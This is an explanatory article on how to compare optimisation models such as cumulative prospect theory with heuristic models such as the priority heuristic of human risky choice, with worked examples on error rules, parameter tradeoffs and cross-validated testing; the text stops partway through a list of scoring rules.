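# Optimisation models and heuristic models of human choice: how to compare them

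## The two kinds of model and the dispute between them

Economists, psychologists and operations researchers build models of choice to describe, and often to predict, which option a person will pick. Most of these models are of two kinds. An optimisation model describes choice as picking the option with the highest value of some function, such as a measure of how useful each outcome would be to the chooser. It usually contains numbers that researchers estimate from data. A heuristic model describes choice as following a simple rule that ignores some of the information and has few or no numbers to estimate. Researchers have argued since the 1950s over which kind gives the better account of human behaviour, and they also disagree about what "better" should mean.

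### A choice between two gambles

Much of the argument concerns gambles, which are options defined by possible amounts of money and their probabilities. Buying insurance is an everyday case. Suppose a phone costs £800 to replace, its owner has a 5% chance of breaking it this year, and a year's cover costs £60. With cover, the owner loses £60 for certain. Without it, the owner loses £800 with probability 0.05 and nothing with probability 0.95.

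The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible amounts, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is a loss of £60 with the policy and £40 without it (0.05 × £800), so a person who maximised expected value would decline the policy. Many people buy such policies anyway.

Expected utility keeps the multiplying and adding but replaces each amount of money with its utility, meaning its usefulness to this particular person. Suppose that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. The model then predicts that an owner whose total wealth is £1,000 will insure the phone and that an owner with £2,000 will not. The prediction changes at about £1,320. A researcher can also leave open how quickly extra money becomes less useful as wealth grows, and estimate that rate from past choices. The rate is then a free parameter,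 a number estimated from data instead of fixed in advance, and it lets one model cover both timid and bold owners.

A heuristic for the same choice might be to compare the worst outcome of each option and avoid an option whose worst outcome is at least ten times as bad as the other's. Losing £800 is more than ten times as bad as losing £60, so the owner insures. The rule uses neither the probability of breakage nor the owner's wealth. For the owner with £1,000, the two models make the same prediction. But if the chance of breakage drops to one in a thousand, the logarithmic model predicts that this owner will decline the policy, while the heuristic still predicts that the owner will buy it. A researcher needs cases like this one to tell the models apart.

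### How the two traditions arose

In the early eighteenth century mathematicians agreed that the worth of a gamble was its expected value. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli rejected this in a Latin paper of 1738, which appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli thought the man should sell it for 9,000 and a rich man should buy it at that price. If both are right, the ticket's worth depends on more than its possible payouts. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, which yields the logarithm used above. He applied this to a St Petersburg merchant with goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea, on a route where five ships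 in a hundred are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles, and by Bernoulli's calculation the merchant should buy it only if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles.

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory a new foundation. They started from a person's preferences between gambles and set conditions on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists these conditions. The person can rank any two gambles, and the ranking contains no cycles. If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of the other two is exactly as good. If the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not reverse the preference. Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the gamble with the larger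 sum of *p* × *u*(*x*), where *p* is the probability of the amount *x*.

The change affects what the model implies about the mind. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, points out that Bernoulli's chooser, read literally, works out utilities, weights them and adds them up. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's chooser only ranks the gambles and takes the top one. The utility function is the theorist's summary of that ranking, and the chooser doesn't use it to choose.

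Experiments then found that people make choices that break the conditions. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky responded with prospect theory. Their 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), is now the leading optimisation model of risky choice. CPT treats amounts as gains or losses from a reference point and transforms both amounts and probabilities, but the chooser still picks the gamble with the highest total.

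The heuristic tradition starts with the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* listed what the classical theory requires of a chooser: a definite value for every possible outcome, a complete and consistent ordering of those values, and either certainty or known probabilities. Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed instead a chooser who sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon defended this rule, even though $25,000 is better than $16,000, on the grounds that offers often come one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also tried this kind of search on two chess positions. There were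 about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations sixteen moves ahead, and looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position cut the number to examine to fewer than 100.

Tversky's early work also belongs to this tradition. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) showed that under certain conditions people's preferences form predictable circles, in which they choose A over B, B over C and C over A. It related these circles to the strategies people use to process the options. A model that gives each option one fixed value cannot produce such a circle except by error. How common the circles are is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later reassessments which found that many of the experiments had compared choices made at different times. A person whose preferences change between choices can show this pattern without having circular preferences at any one time.

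From the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues developed Simon's idea into a programme of exactly specified rules, which they call fast-and-frugal heuristics. In *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022) require each rule to specify how a person searches for information, when the search stops and how the decision follows, precisely enough for a computer to run the rule. They treat the rules as hypotheses about cognition that experiments can refute. They also expect rules with few or no free parameters to predict well when data are scarce, because having less to estimate makes a rule less sensitive to chance variation in one sample.

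### Friedman's defence and the replies to it

The best-known defence of optimisation models comes from a 1953 essay by the economist Milton Friedman. He argued that we can judge a theory only by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic, because no theory's assumptions are. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum gives nearly the right time for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but a badly wrong one for a feather. The air pressure is the same in both cases, so measuring it cannot settle whether the formula is accurate enough. In Friedman's most famous example, an observer makes excellent predictions of an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the geometry and calculates very quickly, although the player does neither.

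A model used this way is an as-if model, meant to predict choices without claiming that people carry out its calculations. Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage had already interpreted expected utility this way in 1948, when they wrote, in a passage that Moscati quotes, that individuals "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". Friedman also argued that the method should work because a player who could not somehow reach the results of the calculation would not be an expert, and a firm that strayed far from maximum returns would not stay in business. This argument is persuasive for experts and for firms under competition, but less so for the owner of the phone, because no market removes people for buying a poor policy.

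In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) answered Friedman's suggestion that assumptions about the decision-maker could be tested only through their large-scale consequences: "But we do have microscopes." Researchers can watch people decide, second by second if they wish, and a theory that misdescribes what they see has failed a test like any other. Simon added that large-scale evidence often cannot separate the theories, because both kinds of model can make the same prediction. For example, economists had taken the fact that demand usually falls when a price rises as support for utility maximisation, but Gary Becker had shown in 1962 that many other decision rules, including irrational ones, give the same result, because a higher price shrinks what people can afford however they decide.

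Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, extended the criticism to models that were supposed to be more realistic. They describe the history of optimisation models as a "repair program". Expected value could not explain the St Petersburg paradox, in which people will pay only a modest sum to play a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected value, so Bernoulli transformed the amounts. Expected utility could not explain the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate the condition about mixing gambles, so prospect theory added further transformations and parameters. Berg and Gigerenzer see the same pattern outside gambling. To explain why people share money with strangers, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt added at least two free parameters to the utility function, for being ahead of others and for falling behind them. To explain impulsive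 spending, David Laibson added one that lowers the weight of everything in the future. In each model, the person still examines every option, calculates a weighted total for each and picks the highest. Berg and Gigerenzer doubt anyone could defend this as a description of how people think.

Their reply contains two complaints that call for different evidence. The first is that extra parameters almost automatically improve a model's fit to known data, so a better fit proves little. Friedman could have accepted this, since he judged models by their predictions. Researchers can settle it by fixing the parameters on one set of choices and predicting another, as the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked had asked of Fehr and Schmidt's model. The second complaint is that the models don't explain the process of choice, which successful predictions don't address. Readers who want only forecasts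 can ignore this complaint, but it matters to anyone who wants to know why people choose as they do, or how they would choose if the information were laid out differently.

Moscati argues that the second complaint also applies to the heuristic models of those who made it. He thinks the mechanisms in these models are too demanding for people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously, so they are as-if models too, and he sees nothing wrong with that. His conclusion rests on claims about what minds can do. Even a short rule may not describe how people think, so its steps need checking against records of how people decide.

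### Two cultures of bounded rationality

Simon called the study of choice by people with limited knowledge and computing power "bounded rationality", a term now applied to both prospect theory and the fast-and-frugal heuristics. In a 2014 article, *Bounded Rationality: The Two Cultures*, the decision researcher Konstantinos Katsikopoulos argued that the term covers two ways of working, which he called idealistic and pragmatic. Idealistic researchers start from axioms of rational choice and relax them, but still assume that people optimise. Their models leave out the psychological process and have free parameters, and are meant mainly to explain known behaviour. Pragmatic researchers start from observed facts about how people decide and assume that people look for a good enough option. They model the process, fix the parameters and put prediction first. They also test models from both cultures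 against each other more often than idealistic researchers do.

Katsikopoulos also finds different stories about people in the idealistic and pragmatic approaches. In the idealistic story, people could in principle work out the right choice but keep failing to. In the pragmatic story, they do well if they learn which tool suits which situation. This division describes researchers' habits, and the mathematics doesn't require it. A researcher can fix the parameters of CPT in advance and test its predictions on new choices, or fit a heuristic with adjustable thresholds to choices already observed.

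### Claims that are easy to confuse

A choice can maximise something and still be a bad choice. CPT can describe a person who gives far too much weight to a tiny chance of a jackpot and so buys lottery tickets every week. That person picks the option with the highest value under CPT and steadily loses money. Maximising and choosing well have long been confused. Bernoulli used one formula both to explain what merchants do and to tell them what they ought to do, and Becker, as Simon notes, called any departure from utility maximisation irrational. Researchers in the fast-and-frugal programme deny that people maximise but hold that they often choose well.

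A rule can also be useful for forecasting without describing how anyone thinks. The historian Allan Lichtman forecasts American presidential elections with 13 true-or-false statements about such things as economic growth and scandal. If eight or more favour the party in power, he predicts that it will win. Wang and colleagues credit the method with nine correct calls in the ten elections from 1984, including Donald Trump's victory in 2016. It failed in 2024, when Lichtman picked Kamala Harris. This record concerns election results and doesn't show that voters decide by counting the statements. Similarly, in the phone example, an insurer might forecast sales very well with the worst-outcome rule even if its customers were in fact copying their friends.

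Predicting what people choose is a different task from choosing accurately. A researcher can count how often a rule correctly identifies the larger of two cities. But whether to insure a phone is largely a matter of taste, so the researcher can count only how often a model matches what owners do. Wang and colleagues observe that psychologists had used rules that consider one reason at a time mostly to explain preferences, whereas Gigerenzer's group studied them mainly as ways of reaching correct inferences. If such a rule picks the larger city as often as a statistical model does, the result shows how accurate the rule is for comparing cities. It is evidence about people only if researchers also show that people's answers, including their mistakes, follow the rule.

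### Prediction, process and transparency

Three criteria recur in the dispute. Prediction is how well a model forecasts choices outside the data used to build or fit it. Process is how well its steps match the way people decide. Transparency is how well a person can understand the model and work out its predictions without help. *Cognitive operations* (Katsikopoulos, 2023) uses all three to compare optimisation and heuristic models, for readers who must choose a model for a practical decision.

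A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Different processes can produce the same choices, so a model that predicts accurately may still describe the process wrongly. For example, the logarithmic model and the worst-outcome rule both lead the owner with £1,000 to insure. The true process may vary from person to person and from day to day, and a model that captured all of this could be hard to follow and could forecast poorly because it would have so much to estimate. Simplicity can also be judged in more than one way. Simon remarked that a theory of maximisation takes fewer words to state than a theory of good-enough choice but makes much stronger assumptions about what the mind can do. He concluded that simplicity should decide between theories only when their predictions are identical. A manager who has to explain a forecast to colleagues may reasonably accept a few more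 errors in exchange for a rule they can check by hand.

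## Writing both models so that they make testable predictions

A researcher can apply these criteria only to a model that makes a definite prediction for every choice in the test. To do this, CPT needs its formulas and a value for each parameter. A heuristic needs an order of steps and a point at which each step settles the choice. Both kinds of model also need an account of error, because people who face the same choice twice often choose differently the second time.

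### Cumulative prospect theory in full

The calculation in CPT starts with a value function, which replaces each amount of money *x* with a subjective value. The reference point for gains and losses is usually what the person has now:

- for gains, *v*(*x*) = *x*<sup>α</sup>
- for losses, *v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)<sup>β</sup>

An exponent below 1 makes each extra pound count for less than the one before. A λ above 1 produces loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

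A weighting function then replaces each probability *p*. For gains it is

*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>γ</sup> / (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>

and for losses the formula is the same with δ in place of γ. With the usual values, it raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. This makes five free parameters. Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known estimates in 1992, and Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, list them beside two later sets.

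| Parameter | What it controls | 1992 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| α | curvature of value for gains | 0.88 |
| β | curvature of value for losses | 0.88 |
| λ | loss aversion | 2.25 |
| γ | weighting of probabilities of gains | 0.61 |
| δ | weighting of probabilities of losses | 0.69 |

With these estimates, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13, and an 80% chance gets about 0.61. A gain of £100 has a value of about 58, and a loss of £100 has a value of about −129. A person with these parameters would accept an even chance of losing £100 only if the other outcome were a gain of at least about £274.

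When a gamble has several possible gains, CPT weights cumulative probabilities. The researcher ranks the gains from largest to smallest. The largest gets the weight *w*(*p*) of its own probability. Each later one gets the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight of the chance of winning more. The weights for a gamble with only gains therefore always add up to 1. Losses work the same way, starting from the largest loss. The original prospect theory weighted each probability separately, which caused problems for gambles with many outcomes. Brandstätter and colleagues give the example of a gamble with twenty equally likely prizes of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 190, against 95 for sure. If each 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, the weights add up to about 2.6, and the gamble looks far better than it is. When participants were given this choice, 28 of 30 took the sure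 95.

The last step is to multiply each value by its weight and add up the results. Insuring the phone is a sure loss of £60, which has a value of about −83. Not insuring it is a 5% chance of losing £800. The weighting function raises the 5% to about 11%, which gives not insuring a value of about −90. CPT therefore predicts that the owner will insure, whereas expected value predicted that they would not.

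These formulas are only one version of CPT. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, combined eight value functions, eight weighting functions and four ways of modelling error into 256 versions and fitted each to the choices of 96 people. The best function for one component depended on the functions chosen for the others. A report of a test of CPT is therefore incomplete without the formulas. The estimates also vary between studies. Stott's median exponent for gains was 0.19, far below 0.88.

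### The priority heuristic in full

The priority heuristic is a rule for choosing between two gambles by comparing them on one reason at a time. When each gamble has at most two outcomes and neither can lose money, a person who follows it takes these steps:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least one tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
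3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The tenth in the first step is approximate because Brandstätter and colleagues assume that people think in prominent numbers, which are the powers of ten and their halves and doubles (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on). The person takes a tenth of the largest gain and rounds it to the nearest prominent number. If the largest gain is 190, a tenth is 19 and the threshold is 20.

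For losses, the person compares minimum losses, then their probabilities, then maximum losses, and prefers smaller losses and a more likely minimum loss. For the phone, the minimum loss is £60 with the policy and £0 without it. A tenth of £800 is £80, which rounds to £100, so a difference of £60 is too small to settle the choice. The minimum loss is certain with the policy and has a probability of 0.95 without it, and this difference of 5 points is also too small. The maximum loss is £60 with the policy and £800 without it, so the owner insures. CPT also predicts that the owner insures, but it does so by giving the 5% chance of losing £800 a weight above 0.05.

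For gambles with more than two outcomes, the person needs a fourth reason, the probability of the maximum gain, because the probability of the minimum gain no longer determines it. The person then applies the one-tenth threshold to the maximum gains too, and uses the fourth reason to choose if those gains are too close. The person ignores everything between the minimum and the maximum. For gambles that mix gains and losses, the person compares the worst outcomes first and sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest amount, whether won or lost. Brandstätter and colleagues tried this extension on only twelve problems and left open whether it holds in general.

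### Four simpler rules

Comparisons often include older heuristics as well. Four of them recur in this literature:

- Minimax: choose the gamble with the higher minimum outcome.
- Equiprobable: average each gamble's outcomes as if they were equally likely, and choose the higher average.
- Most-likely: find each gamble's most likely outcome, and choose the gamble where that outcome is higher.
- Tallying: give a gamble one point each for the higher minimum gain, the higher maximum gain, the less likely minimum and the more likely maximum, and choose the gamble with more points.

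### Two choices worked by hand

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 4,000 with probability 0.8 (otherwise nothing) and 3,000 for sure. Under CPT, 4,000 has a value of 4,000<sup>0.88</sup>, or about 1,478. The probability of 0.8 has a weight of about 0.607, so the gamble is worth about 898. The sure 3,000 has a weight of 1 and a value of about 1,148, so CPT predicts that people will take it. The priority heuristic first compares the minimum gains, which are 0 and 3,000. A tenth of 4,000 is 400, which rounds to 500. The minimum gains differ by 3,000, which is more than 500, so the heuristic stops after this step and also predicts the sure amount. In the experiment, 80% of people took it.

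CPT predicts the sure 3,000 here because of its weighting function. With the same exponent but unchanged probabilities, the gamble would be worth 0.8 × 1,478, or about 1,183, and CPT would predict the gamble instead. A more curved value function, with an exponent below about 0.78, would predict the sure amount even with unchanged probabilities. A single choice of the sure 3,000 therefore cannot show whether the person discounts large amounts, distorts probabilities or follows a rule about minimum gains.

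The two models make different predictions for a choice between 88 with probability 0.74 and 19 with probability 0.86. Each gamble pays nothing otherwise. Under CPT, the 88 gamble is worth 51.4 × 0.561, or about 28.9, and the 19 gamble is worth 13.3 × 0.664, or about 8.9, so CPT predicts the 88. Under the priority heuristic, both minimum gains are 0, so the person compares their probabilities, 0.26 and 0.14. These differ by 12 points, which is enough to stop, and the heuristic predicts the 19. Most people chose the 88. Brandstätter and colleagues report this case as a limit of their rule.

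| Model | 4,000 (0.8) or 3,000 for sure | 88 (0.74) or 19 (0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| CPT, 1992 estimates | 3,000 | 88 |
| Priority heuristic | 3,000 | 19 |
| Minimax | 3,000 | guess |
| Equiprobable | 3,000 | 88 |
| Most-likely | 4,000 | 88 |
| Tallying | guess | 19 |
| Most people | 3,000 | 88 |

Equiprobable matches the majority in both columns, although it ignores probabilities. It would still predict the 88 if the chance of winning it fell to 1%. Two problems are too few for a ranking, and a researcher who picks the problems can make almost any of these models look good or bad.

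Researchers also need a convention for scoring the guesses in the table. Brandstätter and colleagues count a guess as half a correct prediction. A researcher who counts guesses as errors will get a lower score for minimax from the same data.

### Adding error

So far, each model predicts that everyone will choose the same gamble every time. Stott reviewed eight papers in which people made the same risky choices more than once, and found that they usually changed their answer 10% to 30% of the time. The changes follow a pattern. In a 1951 experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a bet in which they had a one-in-three chance of winning a cash prize and otherwise lost 5 cents. One participant always refused when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. Between those amounts, the participant's acceptance rate rose smoothly with the prize.

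A choice rule turns a model's preferred option into a probability of choosing it. The logit rule does this with the difference between the two values:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−ρ(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

V<sub>A</sub> and V<sub>B</sub> are the values of gambles A and B. The sensitivity parameter ρ determines how closely choices follow these values. At ρ = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high ρ the person nearly always takes the higher-valued option. For any ρ in between, errors become rarer as the difference in value grows. Under the constant-error rule, the person picks the option the model predicts with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the same for every question, however large the difference in value.

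Researchers usually pair optimisation models with the logit rule and heuristics with the constant-error rule, because most heuristics only determine which option is better, not by how much. He, Analytis and Bhatia (2021) did this in *The Wisdom of Model Crowds* when they fitted 58 models of risky choice. They argue that the two rules differ less than they seem, because the logit rule becomes the constant-error rule if its only input is the order of the options. The algebra is correct, but using different rules for the two kinds of model still gives optimisation models an advantage.

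Two questions from Stott show how large the advantage can be. The hard one offers a choice between a 40% chance of £40 and a 50% chance of £30, and the easy one a choice between a 5% chance of £40 and a 95% chance of £30. With the 1992 estimates, CPT values the £40 gamble about 1.1 units higher in the hard question and the £30 gamble about 12.4 units higher in the easy one. If ρ is 0.2, the logit rule predicts that 56% of people will choose the £40 gamble in the hard question and 92% will choose the £30 gamble in the easy one.

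Suppose that 100 people answer each question and choose in exactly these proportions. A heuristic that favours the same options as CPT in both questions, but has a constant error rate, fits best with a rate of 26%, which is too low for the hard question and too high for the easy one. A standard score for a model is its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed choices, where numbers closer to zero are better. CPT with the logit rule scores about −96.5 and the heuristic about −114.6. The data are therefore tens of millions of times more probable under CPT, even though both models favour the same option in each question.

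Some of this advantage is deserved, because CPT predicts how strong a preference is, and a model that correctly predicts which questions are hard should get credit for it. Most of the earlier studies that Stott reviewed found evidence against constant error, and it performed poorly in Stott's own data. One exception was a study by Enrica Carbone and John Hey, in which constant error worked better with CPT than the probit rule did (probit is a close relative of logit). Stott suggests that their questions may not have varied enough in difficulty. A single error rate fits well when all the questions are about equally hard.

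A fairer comparison would test each model with more than one choice rule. Giving CPT a constant error rate shows how much of its score comes from the options it favours. A heuristic can also have error rates that vary between choices, if it implies that some choices are harder. Brandstätter and colleagues suggest that majorities should be larger when the priority heuristic stops early. In 90 problems designed by Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden, the average majority was 75% when the rule stopped after one reason, 66% after two and 54% after three. A researcher could therefore give the heuristic three error rates instead of one, which would add two free parameters.

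The logit rule also has a weakness, because its predictions depend on the size of the stakes. The parameter ρ must be about 0.0056 to reproduce the 80% who preferred the sure 3,000, where the CPT values differ by about 250. With that value, the rule predicts that only 52% of people will take the 95% chance of £30 over the 5% chance of £40. No single ρ works for both small and large amounts. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule that uses the ratio of the two values instead of their difference, so multiplying every amount by ten does not change its predictions. Luce's rule did slightly better on average than logit in Stott's data, although the best single version of CPT used logit.

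A single slip can also worsen the logit rule's fit. If the rule gives an option a probability of 0.999 and one tired participant clicks the other, that click lowers the log-likelihood about as much as ten choices predicted at 50%. Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden combined a probit rule with a small constant error, and the combination accounted for one data set better than either did alone. Their estimate of the constant error fell from about 11% at the start of the experiment to about 1% at the end, which suggests that participants made fewer slips with practice.

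### How sensitivity trades off against curvature

Adding the logit rule gives CPT a sixth free parameter, ρ, which interacts with the others. The predicted probability depends on ρ multiplied by the difference in value. Lowering the exponent α shrinks that difference and raising ρ offsets this, so different pairs of α and ρ can give nearly the same predictions.

In the choice between 88 and 19, for example, the CPT values differ by about 20 with α at 0.88 and by about 2.4 with α at 0.5. If ρ is 0.1 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, both versions predict that the person will choose the 88 about 88% of the time, so no number of answers to this question can distinguish them. A choice between a 49% chance of 77 and a 17% chance of 98 might. The version with α at 0.88 predicts that the person will take the 77 in 63% of cases, and the version with α at 0.5 predicts 74%. In twenty repetitions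 that is about 13 choices against 15, a gap that chance could easily produce.

In *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022) studied this problem in a model of how people sort objects into categories, a model of memory and CPT. All three models feed a subjective value into a choice rule with its own free parameter, and in each the parameters were strongly correlated. In simulations, where the true parameter values are known, the correlations made it harder to recover those values, to detect differences between groups and to relate the parameters to other measures. A researcher might therefore conclude that older people dislike risk more than younger people when the older people only choose less consistently.

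This matters more for explanation than for prediction. Two pairs of parameters that fit the same choices equally well will also predict similar choices about equally well, but they can come apart when the stakes change. There are several ways to reduce the problem:

- Include questions that separate the parameters. Stott chose 90 questions from 1,889 candidates partly for this reason.
- Convert each gamble's value back into money before applying the choice rule, by raising it to the power 1/α. In the choice between 88 and 19, lowering α from 0.88 to 0.5 then shrinks the difference from about 34 to 19, and not from 20 to 2.4.
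- Change the error part of the model. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues report that a constant error term eases the problem, and so does letting the parameters themselves vary from choice to choice.

Assuming a constant error rate conflicts with evidence that people make fewer errors on easy questions. A researcher measuring one person's curvature may accept this cruder assumption to get a more stable estimate, but one forecasting how many people will choose each option probably should not. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Heuristic Mind* concludes more generally that simpler models can be more useful because researchers can recover their parameters.

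### Choices hidden in a "parameter-free" rule

The priority heuristic has no free parameters until a researcher adds an error rate, but someone still had to choose its numbers and make decisions about how it works. Brandstätter and colleagues acknowledge this and call its threshold a fixed parameter. They also explain where the decisions came from, so readers can check what would happen with different decisions.

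The order of reasons is one such decision. The four reasons are the minimum gain, the maximum gain and their probabilities, which can be put in 24 orders. In a gamble with two outcomes, one probability determines the other, which leaves three reasons and six orders. Earlier research suggested that outcomes matter more than probabilities, which reduced the orders to four, and people's general caution about gains suggested starting with the minimum, which left two. To choose between these, Brandstätter and colleagues gave 41 students four problems in which the minimum gains were equal. In one, students chose between 500 with probability 0.5 and 2,500 with probability 0.1. With the maximum gain second, the heuristic would have predicted the 2,500 gamble, but 88% chose the other. Across the four problems, an average of 81% chose the gamble with the less likely minimum, so probability became the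 second reason. Data on people's choices therefore shaped the heuristic before its main tests.

The predictions depend just as much on the thresholds. Brandstätter and colleagues derive the tenth from the base-ten number system and call it "a first, crude estimate". In the choice between 88 and 19, the probabilities differ by 12 points. If the threshold were 15 points instead of 10, the person would move on to the maximum gains and take the 88. Rounding can also reverse a prediction. In a choice between 4,000 with probability 0.2 and 450 for sure, an exact tenth of the maximum gain is 400. The minimum gains differ by 450, so the person takes the sure 450. If the threshold is rounded to 500, the person goes on to the probabilities and chooses the gamble.

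A rule also needs a defined set of choices to which it applies. Brandstätter and colleagues intend the priority heuristic for difficult choices, so they exclude pairs in which one gamble is at least as good in every respect and pairs with very different expected values. They found that the rule did best when the larger expected value was no more than about twice the smaller. In the choice between 88 and 19 it is four times as large, so a researcher could count this case as a failed prediction or leave it out. Because the limit came from looking at data, researchers should fix it before running a new test. They should also specify how people decide outside the limit. Brandstätter and colleagues suggest that people might estimate both expected values first and use the heuristic only if they are close, but this would bring back the multiplying and adding that the heuristic was meant to replace.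 They also suggest that people might first check whether one difference stands out from the rest, which avoids the arithmetic but requires a definition of "stands out".

The rule also has more than one version, and some versions add an opening step in which the person looks for a choice that involves no conflict between reasons. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, left this step out because it requires further assumptions about thinking that they had no evidence for.

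Finally, people may differ in the order they use and in how large a difference they need, as Brandstätter and colleagues expect. A researcher can allow for this by trying all six orders and several thresholds for each participant and keeping the best-matching combination. The order and threshold are then free parameters, even though the order is not a number, and the rule's score on the choices used to fit them will rise for the same reason that CPT's does.

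## Testing prediction when one model has more free parameters

A researcher can remove the advantage of extra parameters by fitting each model to some choices and scoring it on others. The result still depends on which choices the researcher holds out, which score they use and how predictable the choices are.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A model with free parameters adapts to the patterns in a data set, including those that arose by chance. Adapting to chance patterns, called overfitting, makes predictions for new data worse because those patterns don't recur.

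Suppose that 70% of phone owners would buy the £60 policy. One model has no free parameters and gives every owner a 0.6 probability of buying. Another has one free parameter, the share of buyers, which the researcher estimates from a sample of owners. Count a purchase as 1 and a refusal as 0, and measure error as the squared difference between the outcome and the predicted probability. The expected error for a new owner is the sum of three parts:

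- Noise is the error that would remain if the researcher knew the true share. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, because owners differ and neither model knows anything else about them.
- Bias is the gap between a model's average prediction and the true share. Its square enters the sum, which gives 0.01 for the fixed model and 0 for the estimated one.
- Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next. It is 0 for the fixed model. For the estimated one it is 0.21 divided by the number of owners in the sample.

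| | Fixed at 0.6 | Estimated from 10 owners | Estimated from 100 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Bias squared | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Expected error for new owners | 0.220 | 0.231 | 0.212 |
| Expected error on the sample itself | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.208 |

With ten owners in the sample, the estimated model fits the sample better than the fixed one but predicts new owners worse. The two predict equally well with 21 owners, and the estimated model predicts better with more than 21. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) make the same point about models of choice in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. They note that a researcher with little data may do better with fewer parameters, despite the bias. Researchers who claim that one kind of model predicts better should therefore report the size of the training sample. They can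 also repeat the test with several sizes and report where the ranking changes.

### Choosing what to predict

The first step is to decide whether the models should predict the majority's choice, the share of people who choose each option, or each person's own choice. The majority's choice is the crudest target. If 55% of people prefer gamble A, a model that predicts A is right about the majority and wrong about 45% of individuals. Chance alone would reverse the majority in about one in five samples of 40 people. Shares use more of the information but can hide differences between people. If 60% of people always take the gamble with the higher minimum and 40% always take the one with the higher maximum, a minimax rule with a 40% error rate reproduces the shares exactly, although nobody in the group makes errors.

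The researcher then needs a set of problems. Random problems show how a model does across a defined range of gambles, but most of them may not separate the models. If two models agree on 90 of 100 problems, a gap of four percentage points means one was right on seven of the ten where they differ and the other on three. It helps to report the score on those ten separately. Handmade problems can separate the models more efficiently but leave more room to favour one of them. Models have ranked differently from study to study, and He and colleagues give the choice of problems as one reason. A researcher who uses handmade problems should write down the rule for selecting them before collecting any choices.

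The last decision is whether to predict people whose earlier choices are available or people who are new.

| What the researcher holds out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Some choices by each person | Accuracy for known people on similar problems |
| All choices by some people | Accuracy for new people on the same problems |
| All choices on some problems | Accuracy for known people on new problems |
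| A whole study | Accuracy for new people on new problems |

To find out which model best predicts an individual, He and colleagues held out some of each person's choices. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, held out all the choices of some people. Fudenberg and colleagues split their observations at random, so the same gambles appeared in both training and test data. They point out that an earlier study of games kept whole games out of the training data, which is necessary to test whether a model carries over from one game to another.

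### Fitting, predicting and scoring

Once the researcher has made these decisions, tenfold cross-validation takes five steps:

1. Divide the data into ten parts. If the test concerns new people or new problems, keep all the choices of each person, or on each problem, in the same part.
2. Set one part aside and estimate every free parameter on the other nine. For a heuristic, this includes its error rate and any threshold or order of reasons that the researcher lets vary.
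3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each choice in the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has served as the test once, and average the scores.
5. Subtract one model's score from the other's for each person, and report the average difference with its standard error.

For a person who made 60 choices, each round fits the models to 54 choices and tests them on the other six. Six choices make a small test set, but after ten rounds every choice has been used for testing once.

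Three scores are common. Write *p* for the probability that a model gave to the option the person actually chose.

- Prediction error is the share of choices with *p* below 0.5. A choice with *p* exactly 0.5 counts as half an error.
- Log-loss is the average of −ln *p*.
- The Brier score is the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

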